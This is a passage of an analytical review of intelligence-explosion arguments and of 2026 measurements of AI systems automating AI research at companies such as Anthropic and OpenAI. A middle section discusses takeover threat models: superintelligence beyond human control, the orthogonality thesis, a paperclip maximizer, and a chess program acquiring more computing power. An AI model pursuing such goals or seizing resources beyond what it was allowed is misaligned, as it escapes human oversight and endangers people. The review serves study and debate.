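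If civilisation is what improves itself, as Chollet and Chiang hold, the question is whether machines could take over the part of civilisation that improves AI, which is how Solomonoff framed it in 1985. Chollet and Chiang's objection therefore weakens the case for Good's choice of standard but does not refute the arguments about automated research.

The writer Magnus Vinding questions whether automation would change much, since technology has long fed back into its own development. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he discusses the common belief that once machines take over the design of smarter machines, the slowness of people will no longer hold development back, and asks whether this would be a radical shift. Chan and colleagues agree that such loops are old, since better chips already run better tools for designing chips. They think the difference may be how much of the work machines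 would do. Better chip tools do not produce more chip engineers, so people were an essential input that earlier loops could not multiply. If AI systems replace them, the loop multiplies its own workers.

### The reply from many fast copies

Chan and colleagues open by recalling the old idea that AI systems would "outnumber, outpace, and outperform humans". Good's definition concerns only outperforming, but the reply to Chollet relies on the other two. If the company with 2,000 researchers could run a million copies of a machine that only matched its average researcher, its workforce would be about 500 times as large. Together the copies might surpass the community, even though no single copy would.

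Such a workforce satisfies the design-only premise only if "the machine" means all the copies together. The workforce also repairs Chalmers's argument that a designer better than its makers can improve on itself. That argument failed for a machine that a community had built or one that was merely faster. But if the workforce can produce a better AI system in a year than the whole human community can, it can improve on anything the community built in a year, including itself, if the community built it that quickly.

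The most obvious of the reply's several limits is that researchers working side by side duplicate one another's efforts, and some problems have to be solved in order. If output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, Davidson and Houlden's 30 copies would do the work of about five and a half people. Thinking speed would then be worth much more than numbers, because it doesn't suffer the same loss. A faster researcher can still finish one step before starting the next. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed would do about 164 times the work of one researcher, well short of 900 but still a great deal.

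Copies of one system may also share its blind spots. If the original misjudges a promising idea, a million copies may well make the same mistake, whereas a million people would not all do so. Drexler similarly valued diverse systems because reviews and tests are useful checks only if the systems that carry them out are independent. Companies can vary the training and instructions of their systems, but nobody has shown how the resulting variety would compare with that of a human research community.

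Solomonoff thought copying a machine was less efficient than building a larger one. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive. Scientists work better when they communicate well, but speech and writing carry little information, and scientists have poor access to each other's unspoken concepts. The parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore suspected that his estimate of the machine size needed to equal the community was too high by a factor of at least 3 to 10. He offered no measurements, and the claim goes against the usual experience that large projects lose efficiency as they grow.

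Other limits come from outside the workforce. Experiments and artificial researchers both need computer chips, so with a fixed stock of chips, each additional researcher leaves fewer for experiments. Thinking faster also does not shorten training runs, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest can take three months or more. If a new generation of AI takes a year to develop, including three months of training, unlimited research labour would cut the year to three months, a fourfold speed-up. Going further would require quicker training, or improvements that companies can add to an existing model without training a new one. Chan and colleagues describe both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go.

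The table compares Good's argument with the versions that replace his all-round machine, or leave it idle, in favour of automated research.

| Version | What machines must do | Whose performance is the standard | What is said to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's argument of 1965 | Far surpass people at every intellectual activity | Any one person, however clever | An intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind |
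| Solomonoff | Match a person in chosen fields, then work in ten thousand copies | The computer science community | At least 100 times that community's capacity within about 11 years |
| Drexler | Outperform people at the tasks of AI development, through many separate services | People doing those tasks | Recursive improvement of AI technology, and services of every kind at a superhuman level |
| The survey question in Grace and colleagues | Do nearly all research and development | None stated, only a share of the work | Technological progress more than ten times faster within five years |
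| Davidson and Houlden, following Eth and Davidson | Fully automate AI research | The researchers at an AI company | A software intelligence explosion, if returns to research are high enough |
| MacAskill | Rival people in the total amount of research thinking | All human researchers together | A century of technological progress in a decade |
| Chan and colleagues | Expand the effective AI research workforce and build systems that expand it further | Human experts in AI research | Possibly, years of AI progress in months or less |

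## The view that neither version of the argument works

The writers discussed so far disagree about what kind of machine could start an intelligence explosion, but most think some kind could. Other critics think Good's argument fails whichever machine comes first, though they attack different steps. Replacing "all intellectual activities" with "design" answers some of their objections but does not weaken others.

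### Is there one thing to improve?

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, mocked the intelligence explosion in a blog post called "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone discovering a theory of "betterness" and using it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds of improvement, this person wins elections or raises a better army, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because "betterness" is just a word for whatever people want, and there is probably no powerful theory of it to discover.

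Hanson thought that "intelligence" had roughly its everyday meaning in talk of an explosion. When people call a person, a company or a machine intelligent, they mean that it has many useful abilities. Making it more intelligent therefore means improving many abilities, and he saw no quick way to do that except by removing something that impairs them all, such as a drug. In an earlier post he had compared minds to cities. He thought New York worked well because people had got a great many details right, so he didn't expect a brilliant theory of cities to produce a vastly better city overnight.

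Good's definition avoids part of this objection because it compares abilities one at a time. But if his "even better machines" are better at everything, someone has to find changes that improve every ability. Under the design-only premise, the machine needs to improve only the abilities used in design. There are fewer of these, but Hanson could reply that they include programming, mathematics and judgement, which have no common theory either.

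Machine learning provides some evidence against him. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, also a sceptic, notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that deep learning had dramatically improved speech recognition, computer vision and language processing, largely through more data and bigger neural networks. So one method improved several quite different abilities, which is more than the comparison with cities would suggest.

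Hanson's conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because he doubts only that one small team's system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He accepts that machines could speed up overall growth, and in 2017 he estimated that an economy run by AI could double about every month. Many machines finding many small improvements could produce an explosion without any grand theory.

François Chollet objects to the idea of general intelligence itself. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. In a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's reply, he argued that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and he doubted that a newborn human brain would cope in an octopus's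 body. If minds are so closely fitted to their situation, improving the brain alone achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise a factory's output. The mind, its senses and its environment would have to develop together.

Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average covers every conceivable world, patterned or not, while the real world is full of patterns.

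- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for a coin with that bias and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails yield about two thirds.
- A person can also notice that heads and tails strictly alternate. Laplace's rule would stay close to 50% however long the alternation lasted.

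Each predictor can predict a wider range of sequences than the one before. People are more general than octopuses in the same sense, because they can function in a wider range of environments, even on the Moon.

Yudkowsky's example shows that generality comes in degrees, but not that more of it is easy to get. He argued separately that a mind always needs some experience to master a new problem, but that this experience may not take long to acquire. His example was again Go. In only three days, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play far better than any human.

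Chollet's view is a weaker objection to the design-only premise, because that premise describes a machine specialised in designing AI systems. But each generation of machines changes the design problem, so a designer suited to today's systems may be poorly suited to the ones it creates. The chips, data and tests it relies on would also have to improve.

More recently, Chollet has described intelligence as having a ceiling. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares raising it to making a ball rounder. Towell agrees that intelligence is unlike height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. Chollet's description resembles his 2019 definition of intelligence, which Thorstad summarises as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and has experienced.

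A ceiling on efficiency matters only if it is close. A designer that gets 90% of the possible skill out of its experience can improve its efficiency by about 11%, while one that gets 1% can improve it a hundredfold. Comparing intelligence with a ball gives no reason to think people are near the ceiling. Even a machine at the ceiling could gain more skill by having more experience, or by having it faster.

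Before asking in 2012 what it could mean for intelligence to explode, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter had worked with Shane Legg on a definition of intelligence, drawing on more than 70 existing ones. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote their definition as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This gives "intelligence" a meaning, but as with Alexander's voting environments, a single score depends on how one combines the results, and it could rise because the agent does better in environments that have nothing to do with design.

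Chalmers's version without intelligence avoids that problem by using only the ability to build the next machine. It still requires design ability to be real and comparable across machines. Researchers could give successive machines the same design problems, but problems that are hard for the first machine may be trivial for the tenth. If they give later machines harder problems, they need a way to tell how much harder those problems are.

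### A change of meaning

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect. They object to an argument, built on Good's, that such machines could wipe out humanity. Its two premises are that superintelligent AI is realistic and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).

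Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well, in which case its intelligence would not be compatible with every goal.

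Müller and Cannon also ask whether a machine with only instrumental intelligence could become dangerous, which bears on the design-only premise. Go programs already far surpass people at choosing moves, but they have no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program that tried to acquire more computing power to improve its chess would be thinking like the general. They see no reason why a machine that could think that broadly would not also question its goals.

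A machine that designs its successors probably needs some of the general's ability, because a designer has to notice when it is working on the wrong problem. But it needs this ability only within design, and it could learn to reconsider its research plans without ever reconsidering whether to do research.

The objection is different for an all-round machine. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at moral reasoning, and on Müller and Cannon's view it might decide that building a successor was wrong. It could still design a better machine, as Good claimed, but if it chose not to, no explosion would follow. A narrow designer that never questioned its goals would be more likely to keep building successors.

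The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, rejects the division between instrumental and general intelligence. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. A superintelligent machine could consider changing its goal, but its current goal is the only standard it has for making that decision. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it will judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether that would produce more paperclips, and usually it would not.

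Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that orders a paperclip maximizer to change its goal, threatening to destroy every paperclip if it refuses and promising it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. He also leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths. If his main point is right, the meaning doesn't change between the premises. But his reply doesn't show that a Go program can design machines, because being good at reaching one kind of goal is still different from being good at reaching many.

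Thorstad finds a change of meaning closer to Good's inference. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the gap between Turing and an average person, but Thorstad points out that this is a gap in design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at design. If the example is about design ability throughout, the gap between Turing and the average person no longer looks small, and it is unsurprising that designers so far apart in ability produced very different systems.

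Neither Good's deduction nor the design-only premise has this problem, since neither relies on an overall score for intelligence.

### Doing a task and improving at it

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that this would lead to runaway growth in their intelligence. He thought people who expected such growth were confusing the intelligence needed for a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but it was people who had improved the algorithms that trained them, and they had found it difficult. People also find it easier to learn a particular task than to learn how to learn. Average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over the past century, and Walsh thinks raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it ever was.

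Walsh is right that skill at ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee skill at improving AI, but neither premise assumes that it does. Yampolskiy (2017) answers in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a system superior to people in all domains is also superior in AI research. Good makes the same deduction, while the design-only premise assumes this skill directly. Walsh's point counts against people who infer from a machine's success at ordinary tasks that it will soon improve itself. The sentence he criticises in Chalmers isn't a clear example of that inference, since it predicts that "we", the people who built the machine, will be able to improve its learning algorithm.

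The networks of 2016 are also weak evidence about machines built for research, because nobody had trained them to write or test learning algorithms. Only measurement can show how well a system does that work once people have trained it to.

Yampolskiy still calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because it remains speculative whether anyone can keep improving intelligence. Neither premise settles whether the machines after the first can do so.

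Walsh also questions the comparison with humans in both premises. He asks whether the machine has to exceed average human intelligence or that of the smartest person ever, and sees no reason why either should be a tipping point. Some say people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes people can design a machine good enough to start an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

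Yampolskiy defends the human level with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a simple universal computer can compute anything a person can compute by following rules, given unlimited time and memory. He concludes that human intelligence is equivalent to a very special kind of machine. But an ordinary laptop is also universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, and it does not design anything. Chalmers's comparison between the first machine and its makers is a better reason to care about human ability, because it makes human ability matter only insofar as people build the first machine.

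Walsh adapts Vinge's example of the dog to argue that speed alone won't produce intelligence. Yampolskiy isn't sure about the dog, and suggests it might learn to play decent chess if someone could train it for thousands of years. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey, replies that machines may also surpass people in the quality of their thinking, through more powerful mental representations, a point it credits to Sotala. In any case, the argument from automated research starts with copies of a competent researcher, and running those faster is more like giving a good scientist extra years than speeding up a dog.

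### Will the growth last?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He called the growth assumptions behind this claim "implausible" in his 2022 draft and "undersupported" in the published paper. The later charge is easier to defend, though he still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the claim is false.

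Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. But the burden depends on how much growth someone predicts. The claim that a few years of AI progress could happen within months needs less evidence than the claim that there could be a leap like the one from mice to people.

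#### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into them.

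Ideas are getting harder to find partly because human researchers have to master ever more knowledge and so specialise ever more narrowly. An all-round machine would have an advantage here, and Thorstad agrees that machines could hold large stocks of knowledge much more easily than humans can. But he thinks the difficulty comes mainly from the problems rather than the researchers, so it would affect all-round and narrow machines alike.

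Progress doesn't have to slow as ideas get harder to find if the effective workforce grows fast enough. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the quality of its software, each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and every doubling also doubles the effective workforce. The second doubling then takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, even though each took more work than the last. But if each doubling took 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19. The fishing argument is therefore decisive only with a measurement of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

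Walsh also raises McDermott's objection to Chalmers, that gains may shrink so quickly that endless improvement never passes a ceiling. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... This is true but not much help, because the series takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. Unless the generations were extremely short, such growth would hardly be an explosion.

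#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. He argues that even if software were easy to speed up, better hardware would still require mines, factories and power stations, and nobody could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may also have little room left for improvement, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time.

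Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks slow progress but doesn't think they stop it. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, and who had computers but could run no new physical experiments. He suggested, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that their progress might be only 50 times faster because they would have to wait for their programs to run. He also noted that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages.

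Thorstad also argues that physical limits eventually halt rapid growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Walsh and Yampolskiy agree that there are limits. The importance of these limits depends on how far away they are, and Yampolskiy thinks they may be too distant to affect what people see. Yudkowsky remarks that a supernova is not infinitely hot either, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

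These limits apply whether or not the machine is general. They apply less directly to a software intelligence explosion, because it assumes a fixed stock of chips. Such an explosion would end when better software could get no more performance from those chips, and that point can't be predicted from the width of a transistor.

#### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than inputs such as transistor counts and computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

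However, the straight lines depend partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are roughly logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Walsh makes the same complaint about the other side's claims of exponential growth.

The comparison also concerns computing power, whereas Good's argument is about designers. More transistors might improve a program's chess only slightly and still allow many more automated researchers to work at once. The design-only premise concerns how much faster the next improvement comes. Thorstad's evidence is a stronger objection to claims about general intelligence, because anyone who predicts a thousandfold increase in general intelligence has to explain what that would mean.

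#### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks the best-known philosophical defences do little to answer these objections. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad can accept that a small advantage in design produced large gains then and still expect later gains to shrink.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* rests on an equation:

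rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add each further unit of intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's own intelligence, the outcome depends entirely on recalcitrance.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Rate of change is proportional to | Resulting growth |
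|---|---|---|
| Halves | I² | Infinite after a finite time |
| Stays the same | I | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Doubles | A constant | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Quadruples | 1/I | Keeps slowing down |

Bostrom supports the top row with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He supposes that a system's ability doubles every 18 months under roughly constant design effort. Steady doubling means that the rate of change is proportional to I, so with constant effort, recalcitrance must be proportional to 1/I. Thorstad rejects both suppositions because intelligence hasn't doubled along with transistors, and the effort behind chips has grown enormously. Correcting them would move Bostrom's case down the table, below even regular doubling.

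Thorstad also considers Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe improvements that could well happen but that Thorstad thinks would bring real but limited gains: refining the first computer emulation of a human brain, training a system on far more text, and running it on better hardware. The other two are a single brilliant software insight and a point at which general reasoning starts to drive a system's progress. He considers both possible but finds no evidence that either is likely.

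The appeal to general reasoning is the only one of the five in which generality itself is supposed to make growth easier. A system with broad reasoning skills might apply them to its own improvement, and Bostrom expects rapid gains if it does. But a system specialized in AI research would already be applying its skills to that problem. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, similarly concludes from his argument that the abilities "necessary and sufficient for intelligence explosion" are those that concern raising intelligence, and that an explosion can happen only if these particular abilities don't resist improvement too strongly.

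The design-only premise therefore depends on the same assumption as Good's, because an all-round machine and a specialist would both need AI research to stay productive enough for long enough. Thorstad's figures on chips, drugs and crops are a reason to doubt that it would, but they come from fields in which the products don't do research.

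## Evidence on automating AI research and on whether gains compound

AI systems now do a good deal of the research that produces their successors, and their developers have begun to publish measurements. These bear on two disputed questions: whether AI can take over machine design while it is still worse than people at other tasks, and whether each gain leads to the next quickly enough for progress to keep speeding up.

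### What the companies measure

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The figure is a share of the lines that went into the company's working software. Anthropic thinks it is slightly too low because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other programs rather than people.

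Lines of code are a poor guide to how much research gets done. The typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that even engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

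Chan and colleagues report that the share of all research work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, a figure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, staff messages and other documents for July, sorted them into 378 narrow categories, and rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26% is work in which AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and had full autonomy in none of it.

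This figure is more relevant to the design-only premise because it covers more than programming. But it measures who does the work rather than how well they do it, so it can't show that AI does the work better than people. Anthropic also had Claude do the rating. One copy studied how staff carried out each task, and a separate copy assigned the level.

OpenAI published its own report, "Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI", in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with two outside measurements, as evidence that the best AI systems can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023, the best systems were limited to tasks of a few seconds. These figures measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, not the share of OpenAI's research it does, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's 26%.

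In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which involve finding out why an experiment or a training run has gone wrong. Experienced human researchers can complete these tasks in hours or days. On some other debugging problems, though, AI can be much faster than people. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

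Anthropic's tests show a similar unevenness. Each time it releases a model, Anthropic asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic fixes the goal and the scoring method in advance, and research often involves choosing the goal.

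Anthropic tested that kind of judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions, deliberately chosen because the human researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the person had done. Anthropic's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the person's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

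In a longer experiment, Claude-based agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

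### How narrow could the designer be?

None of these figures shows how narrow an AI system could be and still design better ones. Claude and GPT-6 are general language models that can also translate, summarise and write essays. When one of them repairs a training run, we can't tell which of its abilities the repair required. To find out, someone would have to train models that lack particular abilities and see whether they do worse research. The companies report no such comparison.

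The figures also describe AI working with people. A model that writes four fifths of the code under human direction has not designed its successor, so the figures don't yet show that any AI, narrow or general, can do that on its own. The ability it still lacks could be specific to AI research, or it could be a more general kind of understanding.

This evidence counts against a stronger claim about generality, that a machine must surpass people at everything before it can do much of the work of AI research. Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research work while people were still better at judging which problems mattered and when to abandon an approach.

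That weakness lies within AI research. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists "imagining AI research is just programming" as a common mistake. His 2026 paper suggests why the weakness might last. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check, and Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power. A program can check whether training code runs faster, but not whether a research question is worth asking. AI may therefore master only some parts of AI research, rather than mastering all of it and falling short only in other fields.

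Anthropic replies that brilliant new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It adds that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people could concentrate on choosing directions, which it estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work. By the same arithmetic as for Drexler's services, if people did 5% of the work, the speed-up would be limited to 20 times unless that share kept shrinking.

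### From faster staff to faster progress

Gains can compound only if AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, which depends on more than how fast staff work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

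AI progress also depends on chips and training time, so a fourfold gain in output per person may speed it up much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood disputes this and guesses that progress would double once staff worked about five times as fast. If Anthropic's staff really are four times as productive, they are close to doubling progress by Redwood's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's own.

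An outside assessment hasn't settled the matter. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence in October 2026 and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

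Even a confirmed doubling of research speed would not show that gains compound. A company that became twice as fast and stayed there would have a permanent advantage, but there would be no intelligence explosion. Gains compound only if the faster company reaches its next doubling sooner, which depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues' r measures this balance. When an automated workforce doubles the total research it has done, it also doubles in size if r is 1, so the next doubling of research takes just as long. If r is 1.5, the workforce becomes 2.8 times as large, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, it becomes only 1.7 times as large, so the next doubling takes longer.

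A simple way to estimate r is to take a past period in which research effort and software quality both grew steadily, and divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software efficiency doubled every nine months while the number of researchers doubled every twelve, r would be about 1.3.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI, measuring research labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists two of these estimates alongside earlier ones.

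| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The range for Ho and Whitfill's third subfield, 0.38 to 2.71, is the widest of the three.

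Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and calculate that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but r alone does not determine that timetable. They average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get 1.40 for λ, the effect of a larger workforce, and 1.01 for β, the growing difficulty of progress. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the output, whereas most people expect some duplicated effort. Halving both numbers leaves r at about 1.4, but progress would then take around 32 months to become ten times as fast.

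The historical estimates may also be too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Companies were adding computing power rapidly during the period, and some software improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study that found a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true value could be higher.

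Ord adds that models in which better software only increases the number of copies of a system describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since the copies could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Whether experiments run short

Erdil and Barnett argued that limits on experiments would stop an acceleration based on software alone, but their only evidence was a figure from manufacturing. A few months later, Whitfill and Wu (2025) published a direct estimate for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

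Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. If the two are easy to swap, a company should shift strongly towards computing. The size of the shift gives the elasticity of substitution, which they estimated at 2.58. At any value above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion and the outcome would depend on r.

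They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that companies need to test ideas at close to the scale of their largest models. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can run, rather than on its total computing power. A company with as much computing power for research as for its largest training run can do one full-scale experiment. If results from a thousandth of that scale carry over to the full scale, it can do a thousand. Better algorithms don't raise the number, because they improve the experiments and the full-scale run in equal proportion.

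With this change the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think that fairly implausible, because if they did, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

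The data are not enough to show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of full-scale experiments, which is the quantity the second estimate depends on. The first estimate also depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used another method, the estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

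The most useful skill for a machine in this position would be getting reliable answers from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. A machine excellent at programming but poor at designing experiments would run short of computing power sooner.

### How long each round takes

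The equations behind r treat progress as continuous, as though each improvement immediately contributed to further research. Ord points out that improvements come in rounds, and he calls the length of a round the generation time. Redesigning the tools and instructions around an existing model might take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades.

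Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a finite date, as in Solomonoff's equations, only if it grows without limit and generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite period. The gains per generation needn't get any bigger. Almost nobody expects ability to become literally infinite, but the result shows that the most extreme growth comes more from shorter generations than from larger gains.

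For example, suppose each generation of AI doubles research ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into five years. If no generation can take less than three months, the process reaches that minimum after about four years. From then on, ability still grows sixteenfold every year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

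Ord thinks some limit of this kind is very likely, because the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. He finds it plausible that progress would first accelerate as machines replaced people, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off. He also shows that returns measured over a limited period aren't enough to tell whether a process will eventually explode, so even a precise estimate of r for the past decade wouldn't settle the question. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the "probably".

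### A range of tasks in place of one scale

The models so far measure research effort on a single scale, so enough weak researchers equal a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli divides AI research into a range of tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people, and holds the numbers of people and chips fixed. Better AI helps by raising capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) or efficiency (the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power).

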